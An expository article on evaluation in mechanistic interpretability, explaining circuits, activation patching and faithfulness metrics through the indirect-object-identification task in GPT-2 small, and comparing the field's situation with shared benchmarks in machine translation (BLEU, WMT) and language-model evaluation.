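# Shared benchmarks and faithfulness metrics for mechanistic interpretability

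## What mechanistic interpretability claims and how a claim can be tested

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by finding the internal parts and steps responsible. Engineers write the procedure that trains a network, but nobody designs the steps the trained network uses to turn a question into an answer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the work as reverse engineering in three stages: breaking the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and checking the hypothesis. The paper defines understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it.

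### A transformer and a test sentence

Most of this research is on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A language model takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

Indirect object identification (IOI) is one of the field's most studied examples. The model must finish "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied the task in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters. They measured the logit difference, the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name scored higher 99.3%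 of the time. On a single sentence, a difference of 3.56 would mean the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John".

Inside GPT-2 small, each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes through 12 layers. Each layer holds 12 attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP). An attention head moves information between positions in the text: at each position it computes a weight for every position up to that point, and it copies information in proportion to those weights. An MLP layer works on each position alone and transforms the vector it finds there. Heads and MLP layers both add their results to a running vector that researchers call the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the stream *h* after layer ℓ is

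*h′* = *h*(ℓ−1) + Attention(*h*(ℓ−1)),  *h*(ℓ) = *h′* + MLP(*h′*).

The final vector is therefore the starting vector plus everything the heads and MLP layers have added, so it makes sense to ask what one head contributed. A component is any part of the network that a researcher can study separately, such as a head, an MLP layer or a single neuron in an MLP layer. An activation is the vector that a component produces on a given input, or a single number if the component is a neuron.

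A simple procedure solves the IOI task: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues argued that GPT-2 small does something close to this. In their account, "duplicate token" heads record at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject) carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it keeps the "name mover" heads from attending to "John". The name movers attend to "Mary" instead and copy that name to the output.

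### Three kinds of claim

This account contains more than one sort of claim, and each sort needs its own evidence.

A circuit claim states that a particular subset of a model's components and connections carries out a behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for the IOI task. To test such a claim, a researcher ablates everything outside the circuit, replacing those components' activations with other values to remove the information they carry, and checks whether the behaviour survives. Wang and colleagues substituted average activations from sentences with three unrelated names, and the 26 heads kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. This result supports a claim only about attention heads, because the ablation left every MLP layer running. Removing a single MLP layer did little harm unless it was the first, but removing all the MLP layers after the first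 left the model unable to do the task.

A causal-variable claim is that some activation holds a particular quantity in a proposed algorithm. In the IOI case, one candidate quantity is the position where the repeated name first appears. Researchers test such a claim with an interchange intervention: they give the variable the value it has on another input and check that the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Wang and colleagues did this by replacing the outputs of the heads that detect repetition with outputs from sentences in which the position information was different. The logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as it did when they replaced the S-inhibition heads themselves. When the replacement outputs came from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position, it fell by less than 8% as much. These heads therefore seem to pass on the position of the repeated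 name and very little about which name it was. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives the general theory behind such tests. The match between algorithm and network is approximate in practice, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that it is usually measured by the proportion of interchange interventions that have the same effect in both.

A feature claim is a claim that a direction or unit in activation space represents a concept, such as the colour blue. Many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts, so researchers search for directions that combine many neurons. They often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires a feature's activation to predict the presence of the concept, as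 when a direction for blue activates on text about blue things. It also requires the feature to matter causally, so that raising or suppressing it moves the model's output towards or away from the concept.

None of these claims implies the others. The 87% figure is evidence about which heads matter for the task, but it doesn't by itself show that the heads do what names like "name mover" suggest. Wang and colleagues needed separate experiments for each group of heads to support that. Similarly, a direction could represent a concept well and still play no part in the behaviour being explained.

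### One intervention, step by step

Most of the causal evidence comes from variants of activation patching, which needs an original prompt and a counterfactual prompt. The two differ in one respect that changes the correct answer. For IOI, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) makes the counterfactual by putting the other name in the second clause: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to". This changes the correct answer from "Mary" to "John". Each name is a single token, so the two prompts line up token by token.

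1. Run the original prompt and record the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Say it is 3.5 (the numbers here are invented).
2. Run the counterfactual prompt, save the activations, and record the same difference, still "Mary" minus "John". Say it is −3.5.
3. Run the original prompt again, but overwrite the output of one head with the output saved from the counterfactual run. Everything downstream of that head recomputes as usual.
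4. Read the logit difference again. Say it is now 1.4.

The replacement has moved the score by 2.1, out of a gap of 7 between the two prompts. Dividing one by the other gives the head's effect:

(original − patched) / (original − counterfactual) = (3.5 − 1.4) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 0.3.

An effect of 0 means the replacement changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means this one head was enough to completely reverse the answer. The researcher then repeats steps 3 and 4 for each of the 144 heads and averages each head's effect over many sentences.

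Patching can also run in the other direction, starting from the counterfactual prompt and restoring a single activation from the original, as Zhang and Nanda did. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses a toy example to show that the two directions can identify different components. Suppose that component C gives its output only if A and B are both working. Corrupting either A or B then breaks the behaviour, so patching into the original prompt finds both, while restoring A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two, corrupting A alone has no effect because B still works, while restoring either one recovers the behaviour.

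When Wang and colleagues removed all three name mover heads from GPT-2 small at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that did not normally perform this function compensated. A small patching effect is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant.

A patch also shows only what the two prompts make different. Both of the prompts above are English sentences about a gift in a shop, so a component that registers any of that will look irrelevant. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to alter an IOI sentence, and each brings out something else. Adapted to the example used here, they are:

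| Names in the counterfactual prompt | What the patch can trace |
|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | Which name is the indirect object, and where it stood |
| John and Mary … Mary | Which name is the indirect object, with its position held fixed |
| Mary and John … Alice | That a name occurs twice at all |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All components that deal with the names |

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) say in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of this kind, that the counterfactual largely defines the task. If the replacement name is random, the model's task is to prefer the right name to a random one, and a different set of components may be enough.

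### Faithfulness and plausibility

The three-step account of IOI is appealing partly because it is what a programmer would write, but that appeal is not evidence that the account is correct. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Researchers had often conflated the two.

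Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness tests should not rely on people's opinions, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Measuring whether an explanation improves its users' performance does not test faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model, and their results would improve, even though none of the highlights showed what the model did. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation could be the worst case in a courtroom, where a judge may rely on a model's explained prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

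For circuits, researchers define faithfulness more narrowly and measurably as how much of the model's behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is removed. The 87% for the IOI circuit is one such score. It fits another recommendation of Jacovi and Goldberg, who expected that no explanation would be strictly faithful and wanted faithfulness graded by degree rather than judged as a yes or no.

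Faithfulness in the narrower sense can miss parts of a circuit. The experiments on GPT-2 small found parts that a merely plausible account would not have included, such as backup heads for the name movers and two heads that push against the correct answer. A circuit without the backup heads can still score well, because they do little until the name movers are disabled, so Wang and colleagues did not regard faithfulness as sufficient.

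The researchers also used the mechanism to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by rejecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. They tested this with passages in which an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", came between the trip to the store and John's gift, so that both names occurred twice. GPT-2 small rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary IOI sentences. In a control, where the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. This is decent evidence for the role of duplicate detection, and it does not depend on any ablation. It is weaker evidence of what the circuit analysis added, because, as the researchers concede, someone could have thought of these sentences without it.

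### Why results are hard to compare

Most tests in machine learning compare a result with a known correct answer, but nobody has the correct explanation of an ordinary trained model. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the true circuit were known, researchers could count how many of its connections a method had found and how many it had wrongly added. Without it, they use indirect scores like the ones above, all of which involve choices.

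Zhang and Nanda found little consensus on how to build the counterfactual prompt or how to measure the effect of a patch. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, they got different sets of important heads when they swapped a name than when they added random noise to it, whichever score they used. Heimersheim and Nanda note that activation patching is also called interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis, and that some authors use one or another of these names for a narrower procedure.

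The gap is wider between families of methods. Barez and colleagues observe that researchers judge SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations with few features, circuits by how much behaviour they recover, and steering vectors (directions added to activations to change a model's behaviour) by how much they change behaviour, although all three can steer a model. Circuits for the same behaviour may consist of whole layers, SAE-like features or single neurons. Barez and colleagues also criticise selected examples and missing baselines, which often leave readers unable to tell whether a method beats a trivial alternative.

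Two faithfulness scores are comparable only if the model, task, counterfactual prompts, ablation and formula all match. If any of these differ, a paper that reports 87% faithfulness and another that reports 95% may not disagree, and the circuit with the higher score is not necessarily better. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, a report on an open competition between methods, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) still described systematic comparison as a challenge for the field.

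Other fields in a similar position, such as machine translation and language-model evaluation, came to rely on shared tests. The first question is whether interpretability researchers can adopt similar standards without an answer key to build them on. The second is whether such standards would lead researchers to build on each other's findings. Barez and colleagues think the standards are necessary for the field to become a "cumulative scientific discipline". The standards may not be sufficient, because researchers could all report scores on the same metric and still be unable to use each other's results if the metric misses what matters about a mechanism or if a finding about one model does not hold for another.

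## How shared tests worked in machine translation and language-model evaluation

Machine translation is a useful precedent for interpretability because both lack a strict answer key. Most sentences have many good translations, but researchers still found a way to compare systems, which Liberman (2010), in *Fred Jelinek*, calls the "common task method". Organisers publish data that everyone can use to build a system, and choose in advance one score that a program can compute. They withhold a separate test set and score every entry on it. Anyone who follows the rules can enter.

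### Origins in speech and translation research

The method grew out of a collapse in funding. In 1966 a National Academy of Sciences committee under John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, persuaded the US government to stop paying for machine translation research. In a 1969 letter to an acoustics journal, Pierce also attacked speech recognition research. He complained that the typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and that nobody gained any clear knowledge from this work, which he called "an experience, not an experiment". According to Liberman, most American companies and academics then avoided speech recognition or kept to very limited problems, such as recognising isolated words from a small vocabulary.

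Pierce thought engineers should wait for the basic science, but Fred Jelinek, who joined IBM in 1972 to work on speech recognition, found an alternative. His group compared algorithms on fixed training and test data with an automatically computed score, so they could measure the effect of each change to a system. Charles Wayne adopted the same method when he started a new speech programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, in 1986. The tests now compared competing research groups as well as algorithms.

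DARPA seems at first to have mainly wanted to reassure sceptics, and many researchers complained that the frequent tests made them feel they were back in kindergarten. The benefits became clear later. Newcomers got a well-defined task and the data to attempt it, and funders could see gradual progress, which justified decades of support before anyone had a successful product. Liberman concludes that, "without any major breakthroughs", a very large number of small improvements eventually made speech recognition and translation good enough for many uses.

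### BLEU

Translation researchers had no score as simple as counting the wrong words in a speech transcript. Human evaluation could take months, which was too slow for developers who wanted to know whether yesterday's change had helped. In *BLEU*, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) proposed an automatic substitute that measures how closely a translation matches one or more human reference translations. DARPA partly funded their work at IBM.

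BLEU compares n-grams, or runs of *n* consecutive words. For each *n* from 1 to 4, the precision *p*ₙ is the share of the candidate translation's n-grams that also occur in a reference. A repeated n-gram counts at most as many times as it occurs in any single reference. For the reference "The cat is on the mat", the candidate "the the the the the the the" has a single-word precision of 2/7 with this limit and 7/7 without it.

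Precision alone would also favour very short candidates, since "of the" matches almost any long English sentence perfectly. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty, BP, which depends on the candidate's length *c* and the reference's length *r*:

BLEU = BP × exp[¼(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + log *p*₃ + log *p*₄)]

BP = 1 if *c* > *r*, and exp(1 − *r*/*c*) otherwise.

Suppose the candidate is "the cat sat on mat" and the reference is "the cat sat on the mat".

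| *n* | N-grams in the candidate | Missing from the reference | *p*ₙ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the, cat, sat, on, mat | none | 1 |
| 2 | the cat, cat sat, sat on, on mat | on mat | 3/4 |
| 3 | the cat sat, cat sat on, sat on mat | sat on mat | 2/3 |
| 4 | the cat sat on, cat sat on mat | cat sat on mat | 1/2 |

The product of the four precisions is 1/4, and its fourth root is about 0.71. The candidate has five words and the reference has six, so the penalty is exp(1 − 6/5) = exp(−0.2), or about 0.82. The BLEU score is 0.71 × 0.82, or about 0.58.

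Most readers would prefer the candidate "a cat was sitting on the mat" to the first one, but it shares no run of four words with the reference, so *p*₄ is 0 and BLEU is 0. Papineni and colleagues knew that scores for single sentences were unreliable, so they pooled the n-gram counts over a whole test set and expected the errors to cancel when people compared systems.

They also compared BLEU with human ratings. Three commercial programs and two human translators translated Chinese news into English, and two groups of ten judges, one of native English speakers and one of native Chinese speakers, rated the results from 1 to 5. BLEU's correlation with the ratings was 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the Chinese speakers. These figures are less impressive than they look, because each is a correlation over only five points and the translations differed greatly in quality, with BLEU scores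 from 0.05 for the worst program to 0.26 for the better human. The Chinese speakers couldn't reliably tell the two human translators apart, although BLEU scored them 0.19 and 0.26. The experiment showed that BLEU could separate bad translations from good ones, which was the distinction that mattered in 2002.

### Incompatible scores under one name

BLEU became the standard score in machine translation. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, examined 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 that compared translation systems and found that 98.8% reported BLEU. The score also spread to tasks it wasn't designed for, such as question answering. Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues (2022), in *A global analysis of metrics used for measuring performance in natural language processing*, found that it was used on 61.1% of 491 language benchmarks.

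BLEU scores from different papers were not always comparable. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (2018), Matt Post pointed out that BLEU has several parameters and that scores depend on how researchers prepare the text, for example how they split punctuation from words. Most papers gave too little detail for readers to tell whether two scores were compatible. Post released SacreBLEU, a program that standardises the calculation and prints a signature recording the settings, so that readers can compare scores with the same signature.

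Marie and colleagues showed how much the settings matter by preparing one system's Chinese-to-English output for scoring in several common ways. The wording stayed the same, but BLEU rose from 36.6 to 39.5 on the usual 100-point scale. Most papers would treat a difference of 1.1 points as significant evidence that one system is better. "Faithfulness" scores from two circuit papers that use different ablations are hard to compare for the same reason.

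Nearly 40% of the papers from 2019 and 2020 nonetheless copied scores from earlier work for comparison. Many also compared systems that had different training data, so nobody can tell whether the new method or the new data produced the gain. In those two years, 17.4% of papers had every fault Marie and colleagues looked for: they used only BLEU, copied scores, didn't use SacreBLEU, ran no significance test and compared systems built on different data.

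Researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics in that decade and presented evidence that they agreed with human judges more closely than BLEU did. Yet 89% of these metrics never appeared in a translation paper at the field's main conferences, apart from the papers that introduced them. The comparability that made BLEU useful also made it hard to replace. Marie and colleagues suspect that researchers kept using it so they could compare their results with earlier work, and some reviewers asked for it.

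### Checking the metrics against people

Machine translation researchers could use WMT, now the Conference on Machine Translation, to check and correct their automatic scores. WMT has run competitions since 2006. In its general translation task, teams translate texts they haven't seen before, and people rate the results. A separate competition then tests metrics against the same ratings. A metric does well at the system level if it agrees with people about which of two translation systems is better, and at the segment level if it agrees with them about which translation of a passage is better.

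This arrangement led to learned metrics. COMET-22, for example, is a neural network that takes the source text, the translation and a reference, and predicts a quality score. Its developers trained it on human ratings from earlier WMT competitions, so each year's ratings could help train later metrics as well as test current ones. Unlike BLEU, a learned metric can recognise a good paraphrase that shares few words with the reference.

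Learned metrics can also produce seriously misleading rankings, as the 2025 competition showed. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 60 systems. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but human raters placed it considerably below the best systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model, did best overall. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025), which presented the automatic ranking, had warned that it might favour systems that re-rank their outputs. These systems produce several candidate translations and use an automatic score to choose one, so they partly optimise the kind of score used in the ranking.

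The metrics didn't rank consistently either. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) found in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that large language models used as judges did best at the system level. At the segment level, three older types of metric beat both them and the trained metrics that had recently been strong. One of the three was chrF, which dates from 2015 and mostly counts matching runs of characters. The organisers called the segment-level results surprising and wanted further analysis before drawing a conclusion.

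*North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from the company Cohere, cites these results to support its claim that learned metrics such as xCOMET and MetricX no longer correlate well with human evaluation. Cohere used GPT-5.6 Sol as its judge instead, without reference translations. The system-level results support that choice, but the segment-level results don't support a general preference for language-model judges.

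WMT responded by relying more on human raters. For its next round, WMT (2026) planned to have humans rate every entry except obviously broken ones, and to publish no preliminary automatic ranking. *In the Blind* (2026) counts 102,060 annotation items on 48 systems in the released data, with 561,481 marked errors. Annotation on this scale is expensive, and the field had introduced BLEU to avoid waiting for human raters. Automatic scores still help developers from day to day, but WMT no longer uses them to decide which entries humans evaluate.

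The organisers also had to give up the assumption on which Papineni and colleagues based BLEU, that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. In 2025 the human translations were in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. Closeness to a reference is a poor measure of quality when the systems' translations may be better than the reference. For the 2026 metrics competition, WMT supplied references for only some language pairs. These were machine translations that people had edited, or that people or programs had selected.

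Human ratings also vary with the evaluation protocol. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares several protocols and finds that they rank the same systems differently because each gives more weight to different aspects of quality. One translation can be more accurate but less fluent than another, and a single score doesn't show how the two qualities were weighed. Still, people who disagree about which of several strong translations is best can usually agree on which translations are bad, and this has been enough to expose failures in the automatic scores.

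### Language-model benchmarks from GLUE to 2026

Evaluation of language models followed a similar path, but much faster. In 2018, Alex Wang, Amanpreet Singh and colleagues released GLUE, a benchmark that averaged scores on nine English tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Participants submitted their predictions and saw the results on a public leaderboard, while the organisers kept the test answers private. Within little more than a year, systems had passed the score of non-expert humans. The models had not mastered English, but GLUE could measure little further progress, so Alex Wang, Yada Pruksachatkun and colleagues replaced it with SuperGLUE in 2019.

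A hidden test set does not prevent this kind of saturation, so organisers have to keep writing harder tests. For WMT25, Kocmi and colleagues used a model to predict how hard each text would be to translate and kept the hardest documents in three of their domains. They also gathered the most recent texts available, to reduce the chance that a system had been trained on them.

SWE-bench Verified shows that models may see a test's problems in training if the problems are public. The benchmark has 500 real software problems, and a model passes a problem if its code passes automated tests. Human developers screened the problems for OpenAI in 2024, but in February 2026 OpenAI published an audit and said the benchmark was no longer useful as a measure of coding ability. Frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found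 that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*; Epoch AI, 2026, *SWE-bench Verified*).

OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, so that percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The faulty problems still make up about 82 of the 500, or 16%. A model that had solved everything else honestly could therefore raise its score only by guessing or remembering what a faulty test required. The errors mattered little while models failed most of the problems for ordinary reasons, but they came to account for most of the difference between the top-scoring models.

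The measuring procedure can also change a result while the test stays the same. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive environments that people can solve and that a model must work out by acting in them. Evaluators run it using a harness, software that passes information between the model and the environment and manages what the model can remember. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% on one that used context-management features designed by OpenAI.

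Both numbers are correct. The 99.9% is the relevant figure for what Astra can do with the best available support. The foundation uses the 62.7% to compare models, since the standard harness is the same for every provider. The 37-point gap is far larger than any difference text preparation made to BLEU scores, but organisers have to fix it the same way, by making the procedure part of the score's definition.

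### Whether data and computing power did the work

One objection to this history is that translation and language models improved because researchers got more data and faster computers, and that the benchmarks only recorded the improvement. Some of the evidence above supports this. The best system in the 2025 translation task was a general-purpose model, and most participants built their entries on large language models too. These gains don't look like the slow accumulation of small improvements that Liberman described in 2010, before neural networks took over translation. He was also writing an obituary for a pioneer of the method, so he was unlikely to make the case against it.

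Data can matter more than a new algorithm. In one experiment, Marie and colleagues changed only the maximum sentence length in the training data. Lowering it from 120 tokens to 60 reduced English-to-German BLEU from 30.9 to 26.6, a bigger change than the improvements many papers report.

But they could see that effect only because they held the test and the score fixed. Shared data was also part of the common task method from the start. Jelinek's group wanted to share the cost of dictionaries and translated texts, and in 1989 IBM donated its English–French records of the Canadian parliament to a public collection. Cieri, Liberman and colleagues (2022) recall in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* that the Linguistic Data Consortium began in 1992 because limited access to shareable data was holding back research. By then DARPA was also supplying common objectives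 and evaluation methods, so the history doesn't clearly separate the effect of better data from that of better tests.

It is unproven that shared tests caused most of the progress in machine translation and language models, because no one can rerun the period without them. It is much easier to defend the weaker claim that shared tests let researchers find out which data, algorithms and uses of computing power helped. That would be valuable in interpretability, where a research group can put more resources into training a sparse autoencoder and still not know whether its explanations have improved. But the precedent comes from systems that people wanted to use. A translation program can improve without anyone understanding translation better, whereas an interpretability method is supposed to produce understanding, so higher scores alone would be a smaller achievement in interpretability.

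### The conditions for a useful shared test

Translation researchers had five things that made their tests work, though they didn't always have all five at once.

1. They agreed on a target. However much they argued over rating protocols, they accepted that competent readers decide whether a translation is good.
2. They had a cheap score that they could check against that target. BLEU was cheap enough to run every day, and human ratings could show when it had stopped working. The check needs repeating as systems improve, because agreement on weak systems says little about strong ones.
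3. They tested on hidden material. WMT collects new texts for each round, which makes it harder to tune a system to the test or to train on the answers.
4. They had many entrants. The 2025 metrics competition drew on about 20 translation systems per language pair, so a metric had to get many comparisons right, including close ones. BLEU's original test had five systems.
5. They could revise the score. The metrics competition gave new proposals a fair trial every year, although the 769 papers show that a better score may change little until authors and reviewers adopt it.

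Interpretability researchers can arrange the last three largely by organising themselves, and they held an open competition in 2025. The first two are harder. Translation researchers could trust a bilingual reader who disagreed with BLEU about a translation, but interpretability has no equivalent judge, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued. Its researchers need some other check, such as a model whose mechanism they already know or a practical task that only a correct explanation would help with.

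## How the faithfulness of a circuit is calculated

Faithfulness is a quick, automatic score for circuits, as BLEU is for translations. Researchers calculate it with several formulas, but they always start by ablating everything outside the circuit, running the test prompts, and comparing the output with the full model's.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged their IOI circuit by three criteria. In the formulas below, *N* is the full model, *C* is the circuit and *m* is the average logit difference. *C*∖*K* is the circuit with a set of components *K* also ablated, and *N*∖*K* is the full model with *K* ablated.

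- Faithfulness: |*m*(*N*) − *m*(*C*)| is small. The circuit does the task about as well as the model.
- Completeness: |*m*(*C*∖*K*) − *m*(*N*∖*K*)| is small for every set *K* of components in the circuit. The circuit and the model still behave alike after losing the same parts.
- Minimality: for every component *v* in the circuit, there is some *K* for which |*m*(*C*∖(*K*∪{*v*})) − *m*(*C*∖*K*)| is large. Each component makes a difference under at least one condition.

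A circuit can meet some of these criteria and fail others. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, *C*₁ and *C*₂, and answers correctly if either one works. *C*₁ alone is faithful and minimal, but it is incomplete. Removing *C*₁ from both the proposed circuit and the model leaves the proposed circuit empty, while the model still answers correctly using *C*₂. The two circuits together are faithful and complete. They are also minimal, but only because the definition allows a researcher to remove *C*₂ before testing the parts of *C*₁. Damage to *C*₁ has no effect while *C*₂ is working. The whole model is always faithful and complete, but it is usually not minimal.

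Strictly, completeness includes faithfulness as the case where *K* is empty. But checking every *K* is impractical, since a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets.

For the IOI circuit, the faithfulness gap was 0.46 out of the model's logit difference of 3.56, which gives the figure of 87%. Every component passed the minimality test, with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference. The circuit did worse on completeness. The completeness gap stayed small when Wang and colleagues chose *K* at random or removed a whole class of heads, but it reached 3.09 (by coincidence, also 87% of the model's logit difference) when they built up *K* one component at a time to make the gap as large as possible.

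"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that push against the correct answer. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so faithfulness alone gives no reason to prefer the 26-head circuit. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads distinguished the two circuits, because the simpler one lost much more of its performance than the model did. The step-by-step search found large gaps between each circuit and the model.

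Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use a version of completeness that takes less compute. They test only the case *K* = *C*, ablating the whole circuit and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. The best score is 0, and a lower score means a more complete circuit. On subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model has to choose between forms like "is" and "are", they reached almost perfect faithfulness and completeness with about 200 neurons.

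This version would detect the missing *C*₂ in the example above, but it would probably not detect missing backup name movers in the IOI circuit. Ablating the whole circuit also removes the S-inhibition heads, and without those the backups receive little information about which name to copy.

### The normalised score

A gap of 0.46 is hard to interpret without a scale, so many researchers now use a ratio. Mueller and colleagues define faithfulness in MIB as

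*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)),

where ∅ is the empty circuit, meaning the model with everything ablated. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and a score of 1 means it has the same logit difference as the full model.

Suppose *m*(*N*) is 4. If a researcher ablates components by inserting their activations from a counterfactual prompt, then ablating all of them is equivalent to running that prompt. The model now prefers the other name, and *m*(∅) might be −4. For a circuit with a logit difference of 2.4,

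*f* = (2.4 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 6.4 / 8 = 0.8.

The 87% for the IOI circuit is *m*(*C*)/*m*(*N*), which doesn't subtract a baseline. By that formula, the circuit in this example would score 2.4/4, or 60%, instead of 80%. The two formulas agree only if the fully ablated model has no preference between the names. The choice of ablation affects *m*(*C*) as well.

Although researchers often report *f* as a percentage, it can go above 1 or below 0. A circuit that leaves out components working against the correct answer can favour that answer more strongly than the full model does. For example, if *m*(*C*) were 5.6, *f* would be 1.2. A negative score means that the circuit favours the wrong answer more strongly than the model does with everything ablated, so *m*(*C*) = −4.8 would give −0.1. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a set of automatically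 found IOI circuits in GPT-2, each with 5% of the model's edges (the connections between components), scored between −0.85 and 0.42 on different versions of the task.

Scores can also become extreme because the denominator is small. If the model hardly distinguishes between the original and counterfactual prompts, a modest error in the circuit turns into a huge error in *f*. In this invented example, the circuit misses the model's logit difference by 0.4 on both prompts:

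| | *m*(*N*) − *m*(∅) | *m*(*C*) − *m*(∅) | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 8 | 7.6 | 0.95 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −1 |
| Average of the two scores | | | −0.025 |
| Score from the two sums | 8.2 | 7.4 | 0.90 |

The same circuit can appear useless or quite good depending on whether the researcher divides before or after averaging. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates faithfulness (*f*) for each pair of prompts and then averages, while Arora and colleagues divide one average by another. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found that very poor scores on individual prompts tend to occur where the model's own behaviour changes little. These scores can distort an average, although Wu and colleagues consider the variation largely harmless because it comes more from the definition of the score than from any defect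 in the circuit.

The problem is worse for anyone who wants to explain a single answer, because there are no other prompts to average over. Wu and Barez (2025) look for such circuits in *Query Circuits*, and report that 1.3% of a model's connections can on average recover about 60% of its performance on a question from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. They present an alternative score, which stays between 0 and 1, as a remedy for extreme values. A bounded score is easier to read and average, but setting the bounds can lose information. Mueller and colleagues could not avoid this loss with CPR and CMD, two scores (explained below) that they calculate from *f* at many circuit sizes, because they could not predict the best and worst values of either score in a realistic network.

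### Other ways to compare a circuit with its model

The logit difference covers only two tokens. Suppose a model and a circuit give these probabilities for the next word:

| Next token | Full model | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Mary | 0.49 | 0.049 |
| John | 0.014 | 0.0014 |
| All others | 0.496 | 0.9496 |

"Mary" is 35 times as likely as "John" in both columns, so the logit difference is 3.56 in both and *f* is 1. Yet the circuit has lost most of the model's tendency to say "Mary". The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence catches this because it covers every token *t* in the vocabulary:

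KL(*N* ‖ *C*) = Σₜ *p*_N(*t*) log(*p*_N(*t*) / *p*_C(*t*)).

KL divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and about 0.84 here, assuming the other tokens keep their relative probabilities. ACDC, an automated method that Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses KL divergence to build a circuit. It ablates the model's edges one at a time and permanently discards an edge if ablating it raises the divergence by less than a chosen threshold. Barez and colleagues note that the result depends on the threshold and on the order in which ACDC tests the edges.

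KL divergence also penalises a circuit for differences that have nothing to do with the task, such as whether it gives "the" a higher probability than "a". It has no natural scale, so a value of 0.84 is not a share of the behaviour explained. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), which scores faithfulness by KL divergence, also compares each circuit with 100 random edge sets of the same size. All 75 of its circuits ranked above every random set, though random sets are easy to beat. Wu and colleagues had numerical problems with KL divergence and used differences in probability or logits instead. Mueller and colleagues chose the logit difference on Zhang and Nanda's advice, but concede that no choice is perfect, since the measure helps to define the task.

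Faithfulness can also be measured by how often the circuit and the model give the same answer. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses a fixed set of candidate answers for each prompt and compares the circuit's answer with the model's, including on prompts the model gets wrong. A circuit that always gave the right answer would have perfect accuracy but be a poor explanation of a model that makes mistakes.

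Unlike these scores, causal scrubbing (Chan et al., 2022) tests a stated hypothesis about what the components inside the circuit do. The hypothesis implies that certain inputs are equivalent for a given component. The researcher replaces the component's activation with its activation on a randomly chosen equivalent input and checks whether the model still shows the behaviour.

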